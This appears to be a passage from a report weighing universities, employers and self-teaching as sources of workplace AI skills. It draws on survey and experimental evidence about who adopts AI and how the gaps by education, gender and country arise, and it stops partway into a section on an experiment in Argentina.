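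Cao measured each major's exposure to AI by how many tasks AI could perform in the most common job among its graduates. On one such measure, accounting and finance were among the most exposed majors and fitness studies among the least. In the 2010s, majors with high exposure grew more slowly, especially at the top 50 and top 100 universities. Students at elite universities may therefore have been quicker to avoid majors whose graduates AI might replace.

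This is weaker support for the widening case than it may seem. Cao did not find that AI majors grew faster at elite universities than elsewhere, and those majors mainly teach people to build AI. The exposure scores also predate ChatGPT. A job in which AI can do many tasks may disappear, or it may be one where skilled users of AI gain the most. An accounting student who learns to use AI well could end up ahead of a classmate who switched subjects to avoid it.

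### Bans, requirements and licences

In 2026, a student's AI education can change from one classroom to the next. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI is remaking the workforce faster than universities can decide how*, interviewed students at North Carolina State University. Amanda Cullen, a first-year student, said that most of her classes had been "no AI" and that many syllabi forbade it unless students cited it properly. Lauren Callen, a mechanical engineering student, took an introductory programming course that allowed help from AI if students uploaded their prompts and the answers. The university has no single policy and leaves the decision to its faculty.

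Two students are too few to show how common either approach is. At Cal State, where far more people answered, bans were three times as common as requirements. Mixed rules would widen the gap if bans were concentrated in subjects or universities with less advantaged students, but neither source shows whether they are.

A ban in one course may also be good for students. Some teachers worry that beginners who rely on AI never master the basics, which they need in order to notice when AI is wrong. Sabrina Habib, who teaches visual communications at the University of South Carolina and was her college's first AI coordinator, keeps some assignments free of AI. In many others she allows it if students disclose how they used it and provide evidence or write a short reflection. Counting bans would make her teaching look restrictive, but her students learn both to work without AI and to account for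 how they use it. Whether students get to practise using AI somewhere in their degree matters more than how many courses ban it.

Cal State bought a licence despite budget cuts, so rich universities aren't the only ones that buy them. Middlebury, a selective private college, had a licence too, but few of its students knew about it. These examples are too few to show how licences and policies differ between types of institution.

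Community colleges are the largest omission, since neither Biasi and Ma's syllabi nor Ithaka S+R's survey covers them. The Texas records do include students who had moved from two-year colleges to universities, and these transfers made up most of the students without admission test scores. Newer course material raised the graduation rate of students without scores by 3.7 percentage points, more than for any group with scores. Biasi and Ma think this is partly because the transfer students had not met such material at their two-year colleges. But the later earnings of students without scores rose by less than those of most other students. If AI teaching works similarly, community college students may gain a lot from it but still need other help to raise their pay.

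### Whether unequal teaching is better than none

The best reply to this argument is that unequal teaching may still be better than none. Without university courses, people would still learn to use AI from employers, who train their highest earners most, or by themselves, which may favour people with confident friends and free time. So the question is whether the gap is wider with university courses than it would be without them.

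Suppose students from richer families would score 70 on a test of AI-use skills without university teaching, and students from poorer families would score 50. The richer students then get an excellent course and reach 78, while the poorer students get a mediocre one and reach 60. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18 despite the unequal teaching, because the poorer students had more left to learn. With a slightly worse course, they might have reached only 55, and the gap would have grown to 23 even though both groups had learned something.

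The reply is weaker for people outside university. Carl would fall further behind both groups, as he did with the compulsory course in the earlier example. Higher scores for everyone on campus are also less reassuring if students are competing for a fixed number of jobs, because an employer who hires only the best candidates will care about how they rank.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to give the same practical tasks to students in several fields at selective universities, less selective ones and community colleges, and to people of the same age who are not students. They would need to test everyone before and after AI courses begin, ideally comparing similar departments that introduce the courses at different times, and then track everyone's pay. If the courses improved poorer students' skills more than richer students', universities would be narrowing the gap on campus.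 The results for people outside university would show how much further behind they had fallen.

Researchers could also learn more by searching syllabi from after 2022 for AI rules and exercises and linking the syllabi to student records, as Biasi and Ma did in Texas. But Texas law requires public universities to keep a syllabus for only two years after the course, and that period ended in 2025 for spring 2023, the first full term after ChatGPT's release.

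## The case that employers matter more than universities

Those who think employers matter more than universities argue that who uses AI at work depends largely on whether employers encourage it, ignore it or ban it. Carl started using AI because his manager asked for a weekly report. If the insurer Hannah works for banned chatbots, her university module would be of little use to her there. Employers can also reach staff of any age and education within months, while each year's new graduates are a small part of the workforce.

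### Why Americans use AI more than Europeans

The main evidence comes from Bick and colleagues, who surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden in mid-2025 and again in early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across the six European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Americans also used it for a larger share of their working hours (5.2%), roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. Between the two rounds, the American adoption rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the German, French and Italian rates rose by about one point or less.

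AI tools cost about the same in all seven countries, so price does not explain the gap. Bick and colleagues first checked how much of it comes from differences between the workforces. They used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method that splits a gap between two groups into a part due to their make-up and a remainder. For each characteristic, such as having a computing job, the first part is:

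explained part = (share of US workers with it − share of European workers with it) × its effect on AI use in the US

Suppose 10% of Americans and 6% of Italians had computing jobs, and such a job made an American 30 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference in jobs would then explain 4% × 30 = 1.2 percentage points of the gap in AI use between the two countries.

Differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together explained 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap, or about 55%. They explained the whole gap for Sweden and none of it for Britain. Occupation, industry and firm size made up two-thirds of the explained part, leaving only about 2 points for age, education and sex together. That figure understates what universities contribute, because a degree also gets people into occupations where AI is common. But even with America's mix of workers and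 firms, Europe would still have had lower AI use on average.

### Encouragement, tools and training

In 2026 Bick and colleagues also asked employees whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, gave them a tool, or provided training. Among employees whose employer did none of these, 10% used AI, compared with 21% where the employer only supplied a tool and 47% where it only encouraged use. Training did not predict higher use after adjusting for encouragement, tools, country, occupation and other characteristics.

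American employers more often provide the kinds of support that predict AI use. About 42% of American employees had both encouragement and tools from their employers, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. Some 44% of American employees had none of the three kinds of support, compared with about 70% in France and Italy.

With encouragement added, Bick and colleagues' decomposition explained more than 95% of the gap with the United States for five of the six European countries, and 67% for Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. This figure and the earlier 55% add up to more than 100% because they come from separate calculations. If large firms encourage AI use more than small ones, for example, the second calculation attributes to encouragement some of what the first attributed to firm size.

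Encouragement was also the best predictor of which individuals used AI. Age, education and sex explained 9–14% of the variation in use between workers in the same country. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raised this to 16–19%, and adding encouragement raised it to 42–47%.

Firms that reward good work and deal with poor performers seem to have more AI users because they promote AI directly, not because their incentives lead people to find it on their own. Bick and colleagues asked employees whether their employer rewarded performance, promoted people on merit and dealt with poor performers. Workers whose answers put their employer one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. But the link disappeared after adjusting for employers' encouragement, tools and training for AI.

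### Why this does not show that encouragement works

These are correlations, as Bick and colleagues stress, and could have other explanations. Managers may encourage AI where it is most useful, and adjusting for occupation only partly accounts for this because two people with the same job title can do quite different work. Managers may also write an encouraging policy after noticing that many employees already use ChatGPT, or people who like AI may choose employers who welcome it. And since the same person answered both questions, a daily user may have remembered a memo about AI that a non-user ignored.

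The result for training may understate its effect. If employers send their slowest adopters on courses, trained workers may use AI no more than anyone else even if the courses help. Employees may also learn from a course that their employer wants them to use AI, and adjusting for encouragement would then remove part of the course's effect. The survey also measured whether people used AI, not how well. If Hannah already uses a chatbot, a course on catching its errors could improve her replies to customers without changing her answer to the survey. The question also didn't cover university courses, so the result is little evidence of whether those work.

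In *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked why European employers encourage AI less. They may be responding sensibly to their countries' labour laws, regulations and skills, or they may lack information and face resistance from staff. If labour law is the reason, urging managers to encourage AI more might achieve little. Sadun called for research that can credibly identify what drives adoption.

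A trial at one of Europe's largest banks could provide some evidence on whether employers can get staff to use AI more. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered plan to divide about 10,000 employees at random into four equal groups. One gets short training sessions, one gets emails that suggest uses for AI and give people an incentive to try it, one gets both, and one gets neither. The training and emails were due to run from mid-May to mid-June 2026, but no results have appeared yet. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, which doesn't show whether they use the tools well. An email is also weaker encouragement than a manager who expects employees to use the tool. Several of the investigators work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the result.

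Employers' efforts can also backfire. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, ran a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer who all had the same AI tool. Some had to use it in pairs, following a set procedure. They produced far fewer documents than colleagues who could use it as they liked, and the documents were worse. Others had training that presented AI as a partner to think with, and their best individual documents were better. So training may improve some people's work even where it doesn't increase the number of users.

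### What happened in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accounting, teaching and software development, and compared workers within the same occupation. By late 2024, 43% had employers that encouraged chatbots, 21% had employers that allowed them, and 6% had employers that banned them.

An earlier version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that 47% of workers without encouragement had used a chatbot for work, compared with 83% of those with it. The 2026 version separates the things employers did:

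| What the employer did | Share who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Supplied a chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The starting figure is lower in the 2026 version, probably because the 47% included people whose employers supplied a chatbot or training but did not encourage them to use one. Daily use rose from 7% with no support to 28% with all three kinds of support.

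Training is more strongly linked to chatbot use in the Danish figures than in Bick and colleagues' surveys, by a wide margin. This may be partly because the Danish figures count anyone who had ever used a chatbot at work, which could include people who did so only in a single training exercise. Workers who received training without encouragement also reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses may be meant more to prevent misuse than to raise productivity, since trained workers were especially likely to report new tasks in ethics and compliance.

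The Danish data weaken some other explanations for the link between encouragement and use. The results held when Humlum and Vestergaard used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own, so selective memory cannot explain all of the link. They also held after adjusting for the detailed tasks people did. Within an occupation, firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement, so otherwise similar firms often chose different policies. Firms could still differ in ways nobody measured, such as having a boss who likes technology. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment that offered Microsoft's Copilot to randomly chosen workers, in which a worker's firm was a key factor in whether they took up the offer.

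Chatbot use was also more equal where employers encouraged it. In the 2025 version, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have ever used a chatbot where employers did not encourage it. The gap was 5 points with encouragement and 3.6 points with training. The gap between younger and older workers was about 40% smaller with encouragement. But Humlum and Vestergaard warn that encouragement without training may widen the gap between men and women in frequent use.

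None of this had affected pay or hours by December 2024. There was no effect on earnings even for people who used chatbots daily or whose employers provided all three kinds of support. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Total hours worked changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked chatbot users, 97.7% said the tools had made no difference to their earnings.

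Much of the change was in which tasks people did at work. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI drafts or fitting the tools into the office's routines. About 17% of users did so where employers took initiative, compared with 8% where they did not.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and employers seem to have made little difference to this. The link was similar whatever the employer did, but it was about three times as strong as average among people who used chatbots every day. So employers may strongly influence whether people use AI, but the one career change that showed up in official records depended more on people's own habits.

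German evidence also limits the case for employers. In *Low barriers, high stakes* (2026), Arntz, Baum and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 employees and found that 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. Employees used AI more often, and reported larger productivity gains, where their employer had formally introduced it. But they write that formal introduction "does not broaden access". ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that German employees use most AI applications without their employer having introduced them. As in the seven-country surveys, training did not distinguish users from non-users. Schlenker, Arntz and Baum found that both groups took part in continuing training of all kinds equally often.

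### What the American lead may be worth

If employers decide who uses AI, their choices could affect whole economies. Time savings averaged 2.3% across all American workers, compared with 1.4% in the six European countries. These estimates are cautious because Bick and colleagues counted savings of less than one hour a week as zero and savings of more than four as five. Savings per user varied much less between countries, from 4.8% to 6.1%. Most of the American advantage therefore comes from having more users, and employers' encouragement is the best predictor of how many workers use AI.

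Across 29 European countries, industries in which 10 percentage points more firms had adopted AI saw output per worker grow roughly 2 to 5 percentage points more in total over the periods ending in 2024. This pattern did not appear between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, which makes it less likely that these industries were always growing faster. In the United States, industries in which 10 percentage points more workers used AI saw output per worker gain about 2.9 percentage points more relative to its earlier trend between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Employment showed no clear relationship with AI use in either Europe or the United States.

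The productivity figures look too large to come from time savings alone. If an extra 10% of an industry's workers each saved 6% of their time, its output per worker would rise by about 0.6%, roughly a fifth of the 2.9% figure. AI may also improve quality or help firms redesign their work, which a measure of time saved would miss. But industries that take up AI quickly may also be better managed, and Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference.

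### Who pays for skills that workers can take with them

Many employers do little to help their staff use AI, which may seem odd if encouragement is cheap and AI saves time. *Human Capital* (1964), by the economist Gary Becker, gives the classic explanation for why firms train too few people. It distinguishes specific skills, which are useful at only one firm, from general skills, which are useful at many.

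Suppose an insurer spends $1,000 on a course for an employee, Hannah, that makes her work worth $3,000 a year more, both there and at every other insurer. If employers compete freely for staff, a rival will offer her up to $3,000 a year more. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, so it never recovers its $1,000. Becker concluded that firms would not pay for general training, so workers would have to pay for it themselves, often by accepting lower wages while they learned.

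Yet firms do pay for a lot of general training. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained this with the help of evidence from German apprenticeships. An employer knows how good its own staff are, but rivals do not, and they may suspect that people who leave were not worth keeping. They therefore offer less than a good worker is worth. If Hannah's best outside offer goes up by only $1,000 after the course, her insurer can give her a $1,000 raise and keep the other $2,000 a year:

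firm's yearly gain from training = rise in the value of her work − rise in her wage

The firm now recovers the cost of the course in six months if the employee stays. Firms have less reason to train workers when workers change jobs more often.

Most AI-use skills are general. Knowing what to ask a chatbot and how to check its answer would help Hannah at any insurer, and at most other offices. Becker's argument therefore applies to AI courses, but hardly to encouragement, which costs little, or to licences, which the firm keeps when someone leaves. Danish employers roughly fit this pattern. Of those who encouraged staff to use chatbots, 61% supplied one but only 39% provided training.

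Poaching is also a weaker excuse for refusing a short course than a long one. Bick and colleagues estimate that, on average, an AI user who works 40 hours a week would need about 2.3 more hours to do the same work without AI. If a four-hour session turned a non-user into an average user, the worker would save more time than the session took in less than two weeks, before most people could find another job. Employers who don't offer one may doubt that it would work, or may not know which uses to teach. Poaching is a stronger argument against a semester of supervised practice. Few firms would pay for that, which is a good reason for universities to provide it.

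Acemoglu and Pischke's condition probably holds for many AI-use skills, because other employers cannot easily tell from a CV whether someone checks a chatbot's work carefully. A trusted university certificate could change that. If Hannah had one, rivals would bid more for her, so she would keep more of the gain, but her employer would have less reason to pay for further training.

Neither theory easily explains the Danish pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that, in a competitive market, people who took up chatbots without their employer's help should have received the benefit as higher pay. These workers' earnings did not rise either. People may overestimate how much the tools help them, or employers may be reluctant to reward the use of tools they have not endorsed.

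Becker expected workers to pay for training through lower wages, and in November 2025 the New York Fed asked Americans whether they would. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), 38% of employed people called AI training important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any. The Fed asked those without it what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. The average was 11.4%, but about 61% would give up nothing and 19% would give up more than a tenth.

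People without a degree, younger workers, and those who had been in their job for less than a year were willing to give up significantly more. People without a degree were also the least likely to have an employer who offered AI training. Leaving training to employers therefore seems to miss many of those who want it most.

The amounts are hard to believe. For someone who earns $50,000, 11.4% is $5,700 a year, compared with about $240 for a typical AI subscription. Nobody had to pay these amounts, and some people may have imagined a generally better employer or a safer job. People who already had access to training wanted an average raise of 24.2% to give it up. The New York Fed's economists think this partly reflects people's common reluctance to lose a benefit they already have.

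### People whom employers miss

Small firms are one weak point in how employers spread AI skills. In American workplaces with more than 250 employees, 53% of workers used AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. The smallest American workplaces were not systematically ahead of European ones of the same size, so the American lead comes from larger workplaces. Sadun lists possible obstacles for firms, including having no nearby example to copy and the cost of a licence for each user, which deters smaller firms in particular. In Denmark, small firms were as likely as large ones to encourage chatbot use but less likely to buy a business version. Carl's manager can ask for a report written with AI, but there may be nobody at the builders' merchant who can show him how to do it well.

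Part-time workers also fall behind. In the New York Fed's survey, 24.7% of them had used AI at work in the past year, compared with 42.7% of full-time workers. Part of the difference must come from the kinds of jobs they do. But a course takes the same number of hours whether someone works two days a week or five, and the employer has fewer working hours in which to recover the cost from a part-time worker. In the same survey, 37% of employed people said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them.

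Employers cannot spread AI skills to people without a job. If Carl were laid off, he would lose both the manager who asked him to use AI and the weekly report he practises on. Much of the evidence for employers' role also leaves out people without a job, because Bick and colleagues surveyed only people who had been at work the previous week.

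## The case that people can teach themselves

Some people think that most users learn AI skills by practising at home with a free chatbot, which they can do even without a job, and that neither universities nor employers need to teach them. They argue that the tools take requests in ordinary language and cost little or nothing, and that a user who gets stuck can ask the tool how to word a better request. The tools also change so quickly that a course may be out of date before its first students finish.

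*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) offers some support for the point about language. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 requests to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had shared publicly. The later requests were more often fragments, and the share that left the desired action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points. Hannah could remove the bank details from a customer's letter, paste it in and type "polite, two paragraphs" without mentioning that she wants a reply. But Šekrst and Karlić did not assess how good the answers were, and a short request may leave out details that would have improved the result.

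Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that most generative AI tools remain free or nearly free. Generative AI also reached 53% adoption within three years, and schools and universities could hardly have taught so many people in that time.

Few non-users see a lack of know-how as their main obstacle. In an older Pew Research Center survey, only 10% of American workers who did not use chatbots said that not knowing how was a major reason they never used them at work. Far more (36%) said their job had no use for them. Some of these workers may be wrong, though, because people who have never used a chatbot may not know what it could do for them.

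Even if most people teach themselves, they may not learn to use AI well, and some may have a much better chance to learn than others. There is good evidence on how common self-teaching is, but much less on how well it works or who misses out.

### How common self-teaching is

Few surveys ask people directly how they learned to use AI. The American Foundation for the Blind's *AI Learning Methods* surveyed people with and without disabilities, and 92% said they had learned by playing with AI on their own. Another 36% had watched videos, 24% had learned from a friend or coworker, and only 9% had learned on the job or from an online course. Respondents could choose several methods, and almost anyone who learns to use AI will play with it at some point, so the 92% includes people who also had other help.

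Generation's *AI at Work* covers 5,549 entry-level workers in 17 countries, most of them without a degree. Generation is a non-profit that trains people and places them in jobs, and all respondents had completed its programmes in 2023 or 2024. About 95% were in middle-income countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil. About 65% used AI at work. Of these users, 52% used it independently, 31% used only tools their employer required, and 17% did both.

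Generation's figures show who decided that the users should use AI but not how they learned, so they don't establish that most were "self-taught", as Generation calls them. Someone who started independently may have taken a course, and someone required to use a tool may have had to work it out alone. People who have just completed a job training programme are also probably keener to learn than other entry-level workers.

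The same survey suggests that free tools are not enough for everyone. Of the 35% who did not use AI at work, 72% were interested in doing so. According to Generation's press release, 30% of non-users lacked training, 30% were unsure how AI applied to their job, and 12% did not have time to learn. Use also varied widely by type of work, from 87% in tech and 80% in customer service and sales to 10% in skilled trades.

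The Jobs for the Future (JFF) survey mentioned earlier, *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), covered more than 3,000 Americans in November 2025. Workers were more likely to use AI on their own initiative than at their employer's direction, though the share directed by an employer had risen from 11% to 18% in a year. Only 37% of respondents wanted to become more familiar with AI. Of these, 62% planned to experiment on their own, which is about 23% of everyone surveyed, and some of them will not have done so.

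People already in education were less inclined to teach themselves. Of those who wanted to know more about AI, 46% planned to experiment and 43% planned to take a paid college or university course. Even so, Jobs for the Future advises colleges to offer practice in real workplaces rather than compete with free online material.

Other surveys suggest that workers mostly take up AI and learn to use it on their own. When the polling firm Ipsos (2026) asked 512 Americans in June why they used AI at work, 51% said it was only or mostly their own choice, 14% said it was only or mostly because their employer required it, and most of the rest said it was a mixture of both. A UK government research programme, which ran workshops with around 150 organisations, found that staff often learn through trial and error, colleagues, online videos or prompts built into the tools. Humlum and Vestergaard found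 that about 40% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot for work even where their employer did nothing to support it.

Most people who use AI at work have probably taught themselves at least part of what they know. None of these surveys shows how many learned entirely without help, or how well they use AI.

### Whether people get better with practice

If self-teaching works, people should get better results as they gain experience. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, examined a sample of a million conversations from February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users were also more likely to use Claude for work, and to refine an answer over several exchanges instead of handing over the whole task.

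Longer-standing users might have chosen easier tasks, so Anthropic also compared people who had asked for the same narrow kind of task, such as a financial analysis of a particular company. This reduced the difference to about 3 points, and it was about 4 points after further adjustments for country, the version of Claude and the type of use. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the figures do not show whether the work was good enough for an employer.

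The difference could arise even if nobody learned anything. Suppose programmers always succeed in 80% of their conversations and everyone else in 70%, however long they have used the tool. If programmers make up 60% of the longer-standing users and 20% of the newer ones, the success rates are:

longer-standing users: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

newer users: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 70% = 72%

That is a 4-point gap without any learning. Comparing people on the same task removes only part of the problem, because an accountant and a student who both ask for a company valuation don't know the same amount about it. People who got poor results may also have given up, which would leave mostly satisfied users among those who signed up long ago. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

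Following the same people over time avoids much of this difficulty. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the first three months of that year, so the people they followed were probably new users.

These users changed very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%. People who used Copilot on at least 26 days wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than occasional users, but they had done so from their earliest conversations. The differences between heavy and occasional users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals over time. Copilot users as a group did change noticeably, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from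 earlier users.

This makes it more likely that Anthropic's result reflects who signed up early, but it does not rule out learning. At the start of the study, 62% of Copilot conversations were simple factual lookups, which leave little room for improvement. Six months is also a short time, and the tools have changed a lot since 2024. An AI model judged whether users had completed their tasks, and two people who checked a sample by hand agreed with each other on only 62% of it. Hicke and Tomlinson could therefore have missed an improvement in the quality of people's work.

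People may stop improving because they settle into habits early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 people who used a free website for ChatGPT's models in 2023 and 2024. Within a handful of sessions, most users settled on a few ways of phrasing their requests, whatever the task. Those who varied their phrasing more at the start kept using the site for longer, though they may simply have been more interested.

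A settled habit is fine if it works, but if Carl's first request for a weekly report produces something his manager accepts, he may never find out that the tool could also compare this week's delays with last month's. When users of the website switched from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, they began to experiment again. This supports the argument that people can keep up with new tools by themselves, but only if they notice the tools have changed. Hicke and Tomlinson think users need help to break out of their habits. That help could come from a course, but also from a colleague or a suggestion built into the software.

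Practice also teaches people little about mistakes they never discover. If the tool puts a delivery on the wrong day, the builder will complain to Carl. If it misstates a policy exclusion in one of Hannah's letters, the customer may accept the decision, and Hannah will never know. Self-teaching should therefore work best where errors show up quickly, and for people who already know the subject well enough to spot them.

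### Time, money and confidence

People can teach themselves AI skills without meeting entrance requirements, and they don't need a manager's permission to practise at home. Critics reply that self-teaching favours people who have spare time, can pay for better tools and are confident enough to experiment.

Many people find their own AI tools for work. In March 2026 Ipsos (2026) surveyed Americans for the research organisation Epoch AI. Of the 373 who used AI for work, 50% used a personal subscription or a free service, 33% used a service their employer provided, and 11% used both.

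People with paid access also use AI more for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for their own subscription and 76% among those whose employer paid. Better access may have led people to use AI for more of their work, but people who already used it heavily may have bought a subscription or asked their employer for one. Free tools could also lead beginners to underestimate AI. If the free version gets Carl's delivery schedule wrong, he may conclude that AI can't do scheduling when a paid model could.

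Who pays may depend on occupation, but the data on this are thin. In July 2026 Epoch AI asked 469 people who used AI for work whether their main subscription was free, personal or paid for by their employer, and grouped the answers by occupation. The smallest group had only 49 people, so a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, even before adjusting for the survey's weighting. Epoch AI advises using the results only to identify large differences. People who never started using AI, perhaps because of the cost, are not in these figures. The October survey, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), used a different question about who paid, so the two surveys cannot be compared to tell whether access has become more equal since July.

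Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. In Jobs for the Future's survey, 37% of respondents said limited time was a barrier to becoming more familiar with AI, and 33% said the cost of courses and tools was. Courses take time too, but most job-related training happens during paid hours. The UK government has tried to lower both barriers with free online courses for all adults, some of which take less than 20 minutes. These add a little structure to self-teaching, though 20 minutes leaves little time to practise.

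Confidence with AI is also unequal. Among the Americans whom Jobs for the Future surveyed, 69% of workers in their first three years said they understood AI well, compared with 45% of more experienced workers. Only 31% of women were interested in becoming more familiar with it, compared with 44% of men. In Generation's survey, 76% of men and 53% of women used AI at work. Much of that gap came from occupation, since many of the women worked in trades such as sewing. In tech, 86% of men and 80% of women used it. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark, the gap between men and women in the same occupation was wider where employers did not encourage chatbot use. Leaving people to learn on their own therefore seems to favour men.

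Supporters of self-teaching can reply that the alternatives are unequal too. Universities mostly teach people already ahead, and employers give the most training to their highest earners. Carl is unlikely to enrol in a degree to learn to write a weekly report, but he can practise on the report every Friday. Even if self-teaching favours confident people, it could leave a smaller gap than a system that offers Carl nothing.

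Researchers could test this by recruiting several thousand adults with different levels of education, including people who don't use AI, and randomly assigning them to four groups. The first group would get no help, and the second would get a paid AI subscription. The third would get the subscription and two paid hours a week to practise alone, and the fourth would get the same subscription and paid hours but spend the time in a class. Everyone would do realistic work tasks before the trial, just after it and a year later, using AI drafts that contained planted errors. The markers would not know which group each person had been in.

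Any improvement from the subscription alone would show how much money matters, and any further improvement from the paid hours would show how much time matters. The difference between practising alone and attending the class would show what teaching adds. Researchers would then compare these effects between people with and without degrees, and between those who had said at the start that they were confident about technology and those who had said they were nervous. If nervous people without degrees learned as much alone as in the class, they would need time and a good tool more than a teacher. The test a year later would show whether the class or practising alone had better prepared people for new versions of the tools.

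## Who gains from AI at work, by level of education

In experiments where everyone does the same task, people with weaker skills or less education usually gain more from AI. But in surveys, graduates report using AI at work far more than non-graduates do.

These findings are compatible because experiments give everyone the tool and measure the gain per user, while surveys measure the difference in adoption between graduates and non-graduates. Graduates as a group can therefore pull further ahead if more of them use AI, even if it helps each non-graduate user more.

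### How far ahead graduates are

In the New York Fed's November 2025 survey, 58.7% of employed graduates had used AI at work in the past twelve months, compared with 22.9% of employed people without a degree. Liberty Street Economics reports a larger difference by income, from 15.9% of workers earning less than $50,000 to 66.3% of those earning more than $200,000.

Three earlier American surveys found lower rates among graduates but the same pattern:

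| Survey | Graduates | People without a degree | Non-graduates' rate as a share of graduates' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, 2024 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Dynata online panel, December 2024 | 37% to nearly 50% | about 20% | 40–54% |
| AmeriSpeak panel, June 2025 | 33% | 12–20% | 36–61% |
| New York Fed, November 2025 | 58.7% | 22.9% | 39% |

The figures for 2024 come from a repeated online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, reported in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. The ranges in the table reflect finer groups. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used AI for their jobs, compared with 37% of college graduates. In the June 2025 survey, 20% of people with some college and 12%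 of those who stopped at high school used AI for their jobs, according to The EDU Ledger's *AI Use Widespread for Personal Tasks But Lags in Workplace*.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because the surveys asked about different periods in different words. The New York Fed asked about a twelve-month period, which helps explain its high figure for graduates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use at work reached about 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey by November 2025. But the public data series described in the St. Louis Fed's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* break down use at work by industry and occupation, not by education.

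The survey's first results were also too low. In August 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming tested two question orders on randomly chosen respondents (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). People reported less use when the survey first asked whether they had heard of generative AI, perhaps because they guessed that saying no would spare them further questions. Correcting for this raised reported use in 2024 by 5 or 6 percentage points. Comparing the original 40% and 20% with later figures therefore overstates growth.

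Lin reports on a Pew Research Center survey which found that the share of workers who did at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% over roughly the year to September 2025. Most of the increase came from people with degrees. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites Census figures showing that 75% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI for any purpose, compared with 33% of those without a high school diploma. People without degrees are therefore also less likely to be practising with AI at home.

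Part of the gap at work comes from the jobs people do. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that about 81% of computer programmers used AI, compared with 11% of fast food and counter workers.

But AI could also help in many office jobs that do not require a degree. Bick and colleagues used estimates of how much of each job AI could speed up to predict how many workers would use it, then compared the predictions with actual use. For customer service representatives, whose work resembles Hannah's, they predicted that 61% would use AI, but 30% did. The shortfall was even larger for receptionists and medical secretaries. No workers who arrange deliveries, as Carl does, reported using AI for that task, though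 the sample may have been as small as 20. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have limited technical skills or little incentive to try AI, or that rules on confidential data may stop them.

Education seems to matter much less among people doing the same task. Knowing which task someone was doing explained 11.2% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this only to 12.7%, while adding each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. However, a real difference by education can explain little of the variation. If half the people doing a task were graduates, and 35% of them used AI for it compared with 25% of the others, that 10-point gap would explain only about 1.2% of the variation, because most of the variation would be between people with the same education.

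### An experiment on education in Argentina

Most experiments that found AI narrows gaps between workers compared people within one occupation. At Boston Consulting Group, for example, AI improved the quality of work by about 43% for the half of consultants who started out weaker and 17% for the stronger half, according to Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*. A consulting firm hires few people without degrees, so this result shows little about the gap between graduates and everyone else.

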